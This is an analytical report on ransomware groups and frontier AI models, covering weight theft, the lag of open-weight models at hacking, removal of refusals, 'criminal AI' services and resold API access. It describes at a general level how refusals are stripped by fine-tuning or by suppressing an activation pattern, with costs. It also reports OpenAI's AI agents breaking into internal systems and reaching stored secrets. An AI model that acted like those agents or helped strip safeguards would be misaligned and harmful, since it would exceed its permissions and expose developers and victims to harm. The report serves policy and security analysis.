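Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4, which include more than 100 new security controls and are meant to stop organized cybercrime groups, among other attackers. They are not meant to stop state programs that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten other groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new kinds of attack using zero-days. Anthropic doesn't name these ten groups, and it is unclear whether Cl0p would count as one of them. Cl0p has used zero-days repeatedly, but it appears to buy them and has nothing like a state's budget.

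An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic's October 2024 plans also included fake weights to detect intruders looking for the real ones (Anthropic, 2026).

The standard is much weaker against insiders than against outside gangs. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. That month Anthropic extended the exclusion to all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who has or can request access to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore doesn't cover theft by the employees a gang would most want to bribe. They would still need a second person's approval, but Anthropic doesn't claim this would be enough to stop them.

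In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections. It recommends security at about RAND's level 4 for models that could replace scarce weapons scientists or automate AI research, but says it can't commit to that without regard to what its competitors do. Earlier versions were stricter and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which suggests that the threshold for automated research may be close. No threshold covers ransomware, so the policy wouldn't recommend level 4 security for a model just because it made extortion far more profitable.

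Other developers have given less detail. In 2023 OpenAI told VentureBeat that it offered its best models to outsiders only as a service so that it could keep control of the weights. That doesn't show which attackers could reach them. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework recommended RAND's security level 2 for models that could greatly help with serious cyberattacks, while RAND considers level 3 necessary against crime syndicates. Google's actual protection may well be stronger. Some companies have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

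Outsiders have little evidence they can use to check these claims. Anthropic reported in 2025 that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the design of its controls, but reviewing a design doesn't test whether a criminal group could break in.

Two incidents from 2026 provide some indirect evidence, though nobody took model weights in either. OpenAI's own AI agents got into its internal systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, normally passwords and access keys, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). The agents had the advantage of starting in OpenAI's test environment. At Anthropic, a few contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw to get an access key, which they used to reach Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. The flaw stayed open for several weeks (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million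 contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

The OpenAI case also raises a problem for RAND's scale, which rates attackers partly by how many skilled people they have. If agents can do much of the work of breaking into networks, ten criminals in 2026 may be able to do what took a much larger team in 2024. Developers can use agents for defense too, and they have better models and more chips than a gang does.

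A model slightly behind the best would be good enough for most criminal purposes, so a gang could target whichever developer or partner protected its copy least.

### What criminals have stolen before

In early 2022 a loose group called Lapsus$, whose known members were mostly teenagers, stole files from several of the world's largest technology companies. It claimed to have taken about a terabyte from Nvidia, and published roughly 190 gigabytes of Samsung's data and some of Microsoft's source code. Microsoft said the hackers had compromised a single account with limited access.

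Lapsus$ got inside companies with large security budgets and, if its claim about Nvidia was true, took as much data as a large model contains. But source code is easier to steal than weights, because many programmers need copies of it to do their jobs. The thefts are good evidence that a criminal group could break into an AI company's network, but weaker evidence that it could reach the weights.

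Lapsus$ also advertised openly for insiders. Krebs on Security reported in 2022 that a leading member had offered employees of American phone companies up to $20,000 a week. Other criminals have tried the same thing, with mixed results:

- In 2020 a Russian man offered a Tesla employee $1 million to install malware on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, and the FBI arrested the man.
- In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer-support workers to copy the records of almost 70,000 customers. The criminals demanded $20 million, and Coinbase refused to pay.

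Support workers are probably much cheaper to bribe than AI engineers. An engineer who earns several hundred thousand dollars a year would risk prison and a very good career, so a gang might have to offer millions. The example ransomware group could afford that, but it would still have to find the right person, and each approach could lead to a call to the police, as one did at Tesla.

The closest precedents for stolen weights are two leaks that involved no hacking and happened after the developer gave copies to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to a model called LLaMA, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. RAND counts one, arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of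 the most capable models of its time. Developers of today's best closed models are far more cautious about giving copies to outsiders.

A ransomware group would probably fail to steal the weights from a developer that actually had level 3 protection. It would have a better chance if an employee with access helped, or if it targeted a partner that guarded its copy less well.

### Use it, sell it or demand a ransom?

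A gang that stole a leading model could use it in its own attacks. The theft would be worthwhile only if the model earned the gang more than a free open-weight model or an account with a commercial service would. Suppose it raised the share of victims who pay from 28% to 30%, as the AI tool did in the earlier example. That increase was worth $1.2 million a year to a core group with affiliates and $5.9 million to a group of the same size without them. The advantage would last only until open-weight models caught up. If that took six months, the stolen model would be worth about $0.6 million to the first group and $3 million to the second.

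If the theft cost $1 million, RAND's upper limit for class 3, the core group would lose money even if success were certain. Before hardware costs, the group without affiliates would break even with a one-in-three chance of success. A model that found valuable zero-days could be worth far more, since Cl0p may have earned as much as $100 million from the MOVEit flaw. But the developer and its customers could use the same model to look for the same flaws. The thief's main advantages would be that nobody could monitor its requests or close its account, and that it could train away the model's refusals.

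Selling the weights might bring in more, but only if the gang could find a buyer. In 2021 hackers stole 780 gigabytes of data from the video game company Electronic Arts, including the source code of a football game, and reportedly asked for $28 million. When nobody bought it, they tried to extort the company, and when that failed, they published the files. More people would want a frontier model than a football game's code, and buyers could easily check the model by comparing its answers with those of the public service. But they couldn't confirm that they were the only buyer, so none would pay much for an advantage that the gang might sell again.

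Few buyers could pay tens of millions of dollars for a stolen model. A rival AI company could, but it might get much of the benefit through distillation. A state could too, but the most capable states may be able to steal the weights themselves. Other gangs have much less money. The thief could rent them the model instead, but would then have to run a growing service while hiding from the police and the developer.

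A ransom probably has the highest ceiling. The most that a developer should be willing to pay for silence, considering only its own losses, is

*M* = *L* · (*p*₀ − *p*₁),

where *L* is what it would lose if the weights became public, *p*₀ is the chance of publication if it refuses, and *p*₁ is the chance if it pays. With a loss of $500 million and chances of 90% and 50%, the limit would be $200 million. These inputs are only illustrative, but the result is well above the largest ransom publicly known, about $75 million in 2024. Silence is also more valuable here than in most data thefts. A hospital needs stolen patient records to stay private for decades, while a model's weights may lose most of their commercial value within a year.

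The developer would have strong reasons to refuse a ransom demand, though. It couldn't check that the gang had deleted its copies, and it would be paying to hide something that governments would want to know about. The gang would also have to reveal the theft to make its demand, and it could then expect a much larger manhunt than an ordinary ransomware attack provokes. Nvidia faced a similar threat in 2022, when Lapsus$ demanded that it remove limits on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards and make its driver software public. Nvidia didn't give in, and Lapsus$ published some of the stolen files. There appears to be no public case of extortion over a frontier model's weights.

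A gang that stole a leading model would probably demand a ransom first, because extortion is the business it already knows. If the developer refused to pay, the gang might publish the weights to make its next threat more believable. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run the model, and nobody could recall it. Other criminals would get a leading model for free, without waiting for open-weight models to catch up. The wider harm from a theft could therefore be much greater than the thief's profit.

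### Buying stolen weights

A criminal group could also buy weights that someone else had stolen. If an employee offered a copy, the group would avoid the cost of a long intrusion and could pay mostly on delivery, much as some initial access brokers take a share of the ransom. The employee would still have to get past the approval rules and the limits on outgoing data. The seller might also be an undercover police officer, or someone might have tampered with the model.

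A state that had stolen a frontier model would have less reason to sell it. The price would be small next to a national budget, and a careless gang could expose the theft or let rival states get the model. But corrupt officials might sell a copy for their own profit, or another thief might steal one from the state.

Something similar has happened with hacking tools. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put tools stolen from the U.S. National Security Agency up for auction. It received almost no bids, and in April 2017 it published many of the tools for free. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to spread to computers around the world. The U.S. government blamed North Korea for that attack, but ordinary criminals soon used the same tool without having to steal or buy it.

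## What can criminals do with openly released models?

A criminal group can download an open-weight model instead of stealing one, and use it without anyone monitoring the group's requests. The model's usefulness depends largely on how far it trails the best closed models.

### How far behind are they at hacking?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the most advanced models in cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a program does. Eighteen of the tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight required a specialist with more than ten years of it. In the second,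 the models attacked simulated company networks. The network AISI describes in detail has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was the best open-weight model AISI tested. On the short tasks, it matched models released four months earlier, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the simulated network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shrunk.

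The network result is weaker evidence than the results on the short tasks. AISI has only a few networks, and it can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results overstate what the models could do against a well-guarded company.

GLM-5.2 had also caught up only with models from just before a large jump in hacking ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest gains AISI had ever seen. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, compared with 41% for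 GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

Later open-weight models closed part of this gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. The model averaged 17 of the 32 steps on AISI's network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten tries. But it never built an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose, while the best models did so for about half of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that Kimi K3 was much steadier than GLM-5.2 on long attacks but solved none of the hardest challenges.

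Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview in April as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could do so too. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but independent tests of GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser support the finding.

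### Why estimates of the lag differ

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability rather than hacking. He took an open-weight model's score and looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. The lag on day *t* is then

lag = *t* − *t*₀,

where *t*₀ is that first day. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3. A criminal who relies on the best open-weight model therefore falls a day further behind every day until somebody publishes a better one.

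The table compares this result with others, including two from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
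| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months by December 3 |

CAISI found that open-weight models lag less in hacking than in general ability, but Epoch AI found the opposite, so it isn't clear that these models are especially weak at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag is weak evidence about hacking ability, because Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data.

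Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. If the questions are public, a developer may train on them, deliberately or not, and the model will look better than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 sets of tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 well behind Opus 4.6 on a private programming test, even though the two were similar at hacking. The real lag may therefore be a few months longer than some of the figures in the table.

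For a criminal, though, the lag can be shorter than it looks, because a closed model's extra ability is no use when the model refuses the task. To measure the closed models' full ability, CAISI switched off many of their safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 on offensive hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

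### Removing refusals

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 look different from SaferAI's at first, because the model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests and well-known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit. Legitimate security testers develop exploits too, so such a request doesn't have to sound criminal. Criminals may therefore be able to use the model for many hacking jobs without changing it. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), users of Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's limits.

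Anyone with the weights can also remove most of the refusals that remain. One way is to fine-tune the model on example answers that never refuse. Another, which requires no training, is to use software to suppress one pattern in the numbers the model computes while it reads a request. Researchers have found that refusing depends largely on this pattern. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how models that people had altered in these ways and the original models responded to harmful requests. In the sampled models, fine-tuning had raised the share of these requests answered from 21% to 78%, and suppressing the pattern had raised it from 13% to 68%. Neither method removes every refusal, but a user can usually rephrase a request or try again.

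Fine-tuning costs little because it uses so little text. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion fragments of text for $5.6 million. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million fragments would take about 1.5 million times less computing, or roughly $4 worth. A criminal group would have to spend more than that because it would need to rent enough chips to hold the whole model. Renting sixteen chips for a day, which would leave room for mistakes, would cost $768 at DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip-hour. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200.

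Most criminal groups wouldn't have to pay to remove a model's refusals, because one volunteer can do it for everyone. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, in September 2026, and a version without refusals was available about a week later, according to jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*. The skill needed to remove refusals is therefore not much of a barrier.

### Adding hacking skill

It is much harder to make a model better at hacking, because the training has to supply a skill that the model lacks.

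Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practice hacking in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on ExploitBench.

Practice of this kind requires experts to build realistic systems with flaws in them, and a program that checks whether each attack worked. It also takes many attempts, because the training mainly reinforces what the model did when it succeeded. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, it needs on average

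1 / *p*

attempts for each success. AISI estimates that a long attack on its simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, one success on a task that the model solves 1% of the time would cost $4,600, and a thousand successes would cost $4.6 million. That is 40% of the example ransomware group's yearly budget of $11.5 million, before it has paid anyone to build the practice systems. Easier tasks cost less. GLM-5.2 averaged about $6 on tasks that it always solved, but a model has little to learn from tasks it already solves every time.

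A rich group could afford a smaller version of this training. DeepSeek spent only $294,000 on chips for the extra training that turned V3 into a reasoning model. The experts would be harder to find than the money, and the result might not stay useful for long. Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 about six weeks after GLM-5.2's release, so a group that had spent those weeks improving GLM-5.2 could have ended up with a worse model than one it could download for free.

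Improving the software around the model is probably a better investment. An agent needs a program that gives it tools, keeps notes on what it has tried and restarts it when it gets stuck. Writing that program takes good programmers who know something about hacking, and ransomware groups already employ such people. A group can also keep most of the software when it switches to a newer model.

Some jobs fall between changing a model's behavior and adding to its skills. For example, a group could fine-tune a model on old negotiations to make it sound more like the group's best negotiator. This would be cheap because the model can already write and bargain, but putting a few good examples in the model's instructions might work just as well.

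### A test on Firefox

Epoch AI's experiments on Firefox provide some of the clearest evidence of what an open-weight model can do for an attacker. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, the corrected code often becomes public before users receive the update. Anyone who can identify the flaw from that code has a short time to attack people who still have the old version.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 developed exploits from Firefox's security fixes without human help, for about $1,000 of computing per release. The exploits let an attacker read any file, including saved passwords, on the computer of someone who merely opened a web page. According to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, the method worked on all six releases between September 17 and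 October 26, 2026, and each exploit took the model 12 to 48 hours.

Cl0p's code for attacking Accellion's software reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but it used a zero-day (a flaw with no fix yet) and reached many organizations at once. By contrast, an exploit built from a published fix stops working on a device once the update is installed, and the attacker still has to get victims to open the web page that carries it.

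The six successes are also not independent, because GLM-5.3 used the same flaw each time to break out of the protected area in which Firefox handles web pages. Nobody had published the flaw, and the model rediscovered it each time. Mozilla fixed it on October 27 after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. The model could evidently find an unknown flaw in important software, but six releases of one browser don't show how often it would succeed elsewhere. Epoch AI's researchers also designed the setup in which the model worked, and a gang would need someone who could do the same.

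### Who uses uncensored models, and for what?

Lin and colleagues tried to count the uncensored models people had shared on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. In mid-2024 it held more than 700,000 models. Each takes at least ten minutes to install, so installing them one after another would take more than 13 years. The researchers instead traced which models came from which. A model's page often lists its parent model and the data its maker used. If the parent doesn't refuse harmful requests, or if the maker fine-tuned the new model on harmful text, the new model probably won't refuse them either.

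The researchers collected 17,104 models by searching for words such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular models. They linked these models to each other and to 1,309 training datasets. They labeled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as having refusal training, then trained a neural network on these examples to infer the labels of the rest from their descriptions and links. The network correctly classified about 99% of the labeled models kept out of its training, and it identified 11,598 uncensored models in all.

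To check the result, the researchers sent 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models. The 84 models that the network had classed as uncensored answered 69% of the requests on average, compared with 23% for the other 22. The researchers judged all 84 uncensored labels correct. If the sample was representative, probably fewer than about 4% of the uncensored labels are wrong, based on a common rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size).

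The total of 11,598 makes the supply look more varied than it is. About three-quarters of the models are compressed copies of other uncensored models, made to fit on smaller computers. Without them, about 3,000 remain. The total also includes ordinary models that never had refusal training. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had nearly 20 million downloads, so download counts are a poor measure of criminal demand.

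Most of the uses that the researchers found were not hacking. They sorted the models by the words in their descriptions, and a model could fall into several groups:

- 5,056 offered uncensored content in general.
- 3,446 were for role-play, often sexual.
- 807 were for programming without restrictions.
- 413, or under 4%, were for offensive security, which includes legitimate testing.

The pattern was similar for finished products. Of 52 websites that ran on uncensored models, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some of the sexual services are themselves criminal, since the researchers found material involving children.

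The researchers also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty advertised products, and in the other 12, experienced users taught others how to run a model themselves instead of paying for a criminal service. The researchers searched for the names of known models, so they would have missed sellers who hid which model their product used. They would also have missed anything that groups discussed in private. Their data ends in July 2025, before open-weight models became good at long hacking tasks, so hacking may make up a larger share of the use now.

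### What do sellers of "criminal AI" sell?

Criminals without technical skill can buy access to a chatbot that somebody else has set up. The best-known example is WormGPT, which appeared on forums in 2023. Its seller said it ran on GPT-J, a free model from 2021 with six billion weights. A model that small could help with scam emails and simple code, but it was already far behind the best closed models when WormGPT went on sale.

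More recent products may be no more special. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in Saint Petersburg analyzed the leaked source code of one service advertised as an AI for hackers. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the service ran on an ordinary open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The operators had instructed the model to act as an AI without restrictions, and it based its answers on public security articles. The advertisements also promised viruses that constantly change their form and automatic scanning for weak points, but neither feature existed.

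More than 4,000 people had registered with the service, and about 200 had paid. Similar services charge $60 to $700. If each of the 200 paid once at a price in that range, the operators earned between $12,000 and $140,000. By comparison, Muah.AI, a sexual role-play service that Lin and colleagues studied, had more than 14,000 active users, and its cheapest subscription cost $19.99 a month.

Fraud is easy in this market because buyers often can't tell which model they are using and can't complain to the authorities if it disappoints them. A seller who has a better model may struggle to prove it, so even honest sellers have little reason to spend money on one. The low share of registered users who paid suggests that many had doubts, though some may have lost interest.

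The leak is a reason not to treat advertisements for "criminal AI" as evidence that criminals have built advanced models. A capable ransomware group would have little use for a service like the leaked one, since it could download a stronger model itself. But one leaked service can't represent the whole market, and a supplier with a good product could rent it privately to a few trusted groups.

### What does it cost to run a large model?

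Since the weights have to fit in the chips' memory, the number of chips needed is at least

*n* = *W* · *b* / *m*,

where *W* is the number of weights, *b* is the number of bytes for each weight and *m* is the memory of one chip. Renting them all year costs *n* · 8,760 · *p*, where *p* is the price of a chip-hour.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed. At one byte per weight, they take up 2,800 gigabytes. A common data-center chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 would need at least 20 chips, which in practice means three eight-chip servers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion weights. At one byte per weight, it would fit easily on four chips. At half a byte, it takes up 160 gigabytes, which a powerful home machine can hold. Suitable hardware costs $5,000 to $15,000, according to the article on jyn.dev.

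The table assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour and compares the costs with the example group's $11.5 million a year.

| Model | Hardware | Cost | Share of yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, compressed | Own machine | $5,000–15,000, paid once | About 0.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4 rented chips | $70,000 a year | 0.6% |
| A model with a trillion weights | 8 rented chips | $140,000 a year | 1.2% |
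| Kimi K3 | 24 rented chips | $420,000 a year | 3.7% |

Newer chips cost more to rent, but even at twice the price, running Kimi K3 would take only about 7% of the budget. If the model raised the share of victims who pay from 28% to 30%, the example group's core would take in about $1.2 million more a year. An increase to 28.7% would cover the rent on all 24 chips. The core could also recover the rent by sharing the model with 100 affiliates and charging each $4,200 a year.

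Smaller groups have fewer options. The average ransomware brand outside the top ten has about $140,000 a year to spend, and buying an eight-chip server would use up all of it. The group could instead rent a server when it had work for it. Two days' rental would cost $768, which is roughly consistent with the $1,000 that Epoch AI spent on each Firefox exploit. The group could also buy a machine that runs a smaller model and lag further behind the best models. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models within a year.

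Paying a hosting company for each request can be cheaper than renting a server. AISI calculated that an attack on its simulated network, limited to 100 million text fragments, would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Renting an eight-chip server full time would become cheaper only if a group made more than about 3,000 such attacks a year with GLM-5.2, or eight a day. But the hosting company could see the requests, so a group that values secrecy might still pay for its own server.

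A rented server leaves records with the cloud company, which could give them to the police. A machine in someone's apartment avoids this, though police could seize it. Either way, the group needs somebody who can install the model and keep it running. Far more people can do this than can train a model, though at least one member of The Gentlemen could not.

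## How do criminals get access to commercial models?

The companies that sell access to commercial models don't want criminals as customers, so criminals sign up under false names, buy or steal other people's accounts, or take over other people's servers. Commercial services appeal to them because the best commercial models are usually some months ahead of open-weight ones, and using them doesn't require the hardware and skilled installer that a large open-weight model does.

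### Four kinds of access

AI companies issue access keys as well as ordinary accounts. A customer's software sends its key, a string of characters, with each request so the company knows whom to bill. Anyone who copies the key can send requests too. Some organizations also run models on their own servers and accidentally leave them open to the internet.

| Form of access | What the criminal gets | Who pays | What usually ends it |
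|---|---|---|---|
| Account under a false name | The public models, with their usual safeguards | The criminal, or the provider through free credits | A ban |
| Stolen or resold account | The same, under someone else's name | Often the account's owner | The owner or the provider notices |
| Stolen access key | Large numbers of automated requests, enough to run agents | The key's owner | A spending limit or a shocking bill |
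| Hijacked server | Whatever model the owner runs | The server's owner | The owner closes the gap |

Free trials attract false sign-ups on a large scale. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes one AI video service that received more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses. Okta sells login security, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

Many stolen accounts come from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and session tokens from infected computers. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies one may not need the password. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined data from 5,871 infected computers, which a criminal seller released as a free sample in August 2026. It found login tokens for Anthropic on 404 of the computers, or 7%, and 164 of the 561 tokens hadn't yet expired. It also found 24 working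 access keys for four AI services. Okta concludes that most of the computers held AI-related tokens, but it counts general Google logins, which people have whether or not they use AI.

### Black Basta's ChatGPT accounts

Leaked chats show how Black Basta, a leading ransomware group, got access to commercial models in 2023 and 2024. According to Trellix, its leader, GG, bought ChatGPT accounts through an online marketplace and sometimes shared the logins with his team. Abnormal AI's *Exploring Black Basta’s Use of Generative AI to Supercharge Cybercrime* (2025) calls the accounts stolen, but the messages it reproduces show only a listing for a paid account, which the seller could have registered himself.

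The group used ChatGPT for fairly small jobs:

- In February 2024 a member called NN connected to a victim's computer while an employee was using it. The employee panicked, so NN had ChatGPT write a message describing a routine network check. The employee thanked him for explaining.
- Mecor, who wrote the Pikabot malware, asked for help with a program that wouldn't run on one type of processor.
- GG told YY, the group's main ransomware programmer, to use ChatGPT to rewrite tools in another programming language because security software had started to detect them.
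- Tinker, a negotiator, said ChatGPT could automate his searches for contact details at victim companies.

Abnormal AI's conclusion that AI had become part of the group's operations seems too strong. When GG offered YY an account in April 2024, YY replied that he had nothing to ask it. In October 2023, GG was eager to find WormGPT, a much weaker chatbot, but neither Trellix nor Abnormal AI reports that he got it. The chats end before AI agents could do long hacking tasks, so a similar group would probably find more uses for an account today.

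### Stolen keys and the people who resell them

Microsoft uses the name Storm-2139 for a network that broke into customers' AI accounts and resold the access. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected login details that customers had exposed on public websites. "Creators" wrote tools to bypass the safeguards, "providers" adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users made content with them. The arrangement resembles ransomware-as-a-service, but according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, Microsoft's complaint concerns sexual images, including fake ones of celebrities.

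Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website that the network relied on. Members started guessing online at each other's identities, and suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. By February 2025 Microsoft had named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and was preparing to refer the case to police. The resellers had evidently been careless about hiding their identities, and a ransomware group that bought from similar resellers would be trusting them with its own secrets.

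The wider trade in stolen access continued. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and reached $1 million at some organizations before anyone cut the thieves off. Some criminals specialized in breaking in, while others ran gateways that pooled and resold stolen access.

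*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a gateway that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while running up almost $1 million on one victim's account. In another case, thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Intruders had switched on AI services that several victims had never used.

Victims owed these sums, but the criminals earned much less. At $60 a month, the gateway would have needed more than 16,000 monthly payments to take in $1 million.

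### What resold access costs

Sellers typically charge 70% to 90% less than the official price, according to Okta. One seller, which charged 85% to 95% less, openly explained that it opened many cloud accounts, each with free credit for new customers, and spread its buyers' requests across them. Other resellers exploit free trials and unprotected customer-support chatbots, or pay with stolen cards, according to Willison (2026).

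Okta found that two English-language sellers, which had left their user numbers exposed, each had fewer than 1,000 users. Chinese-language sellers appear to be far bigger. But many of their customers are ordinary programmers who can't buy American models directly, so the size of that market is a poor measure of criminal demand.

The discount hardly matters to a rich ransomware group. An attack on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 at the official price of Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and would cost $4 to $13 from the seller that charged 5% to 15% of that price. Even at the official price, 1,000 such attacks a year would cost less than 1% of the example group's $11.5 million. The better reason to use a reseller is that the AI company sees the reseller's account instead of the group's.

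Price does matter to smaller groups and individual affiliates. A hundred subscriptions at $60 a month would cost $72,000 a year, about half the rent on an eight-chip server, and would give access to better models than the server could run. Prices can stay that low only as long as someone else pays for the usage.

### Do buyers get what they pay for?

Criminals often don't get access to commercial models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services academic researchers had used, and tested three of them on eight models each. They sent a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. When they tried this method on services whose real model they knew, it gave the right result 96% of the time.

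Of the 24 services, 11 failed the test. For four of them, the closest match was a newer or stronger model than the one advertised, so at most seven look like a seller cheating customers. Among those seven, two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled a free model with only nine billion weights.

Passing the test didn't guarantee good results either. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the three resellers, even though all three appeared to be using the right model. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why. A criminal who planned an attack around such a service might blame the model for mistakes that the reseller caused.

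The resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied served researchers, but they were still hard to hold to account. Fifteen of the 17 had no verifiable identity, and four had shut down by the time the study came out. Sellers on criminal forums have even less to fear from unhappy customers. Okta describes one who charged $40 for an account that would supposedly become a paid subscription after a free trial. It was a scam, and a well-known forum had already removed him for cheating people.

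Resellers can also read customers' requests and the models' answers. Some resellers in China sell these as training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. A ransomware group's requests might include victims' names, passwords and stolen documents. A dishonest reseller could sell these to a rival, and police could take over the service and read everything, much as they did with EncroChat's encrypted phones.

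### Hijacked servers

Criminals constantly look for exposed AI servers. Researchers at Pillar Security set up a decoy that imitated a badly protected AI server and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days. They traced some to an online business that resold access to more than 30 AI providers (Cohen and Fogel, 2026, *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*). The business usually tested a server within two to eight hours of it appearing in public scans of the internet.

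In October 2026 another security company, Symantec, described an agent that runs on models it takes over. The hijacked model's instructions were to find targets, break in, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, according to Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. The model had about 74 tools and could take up to 100,000 steps without human input. Symantec said that none of the techniques was new but that combining them in one agent lowered the skill an attacker needs.

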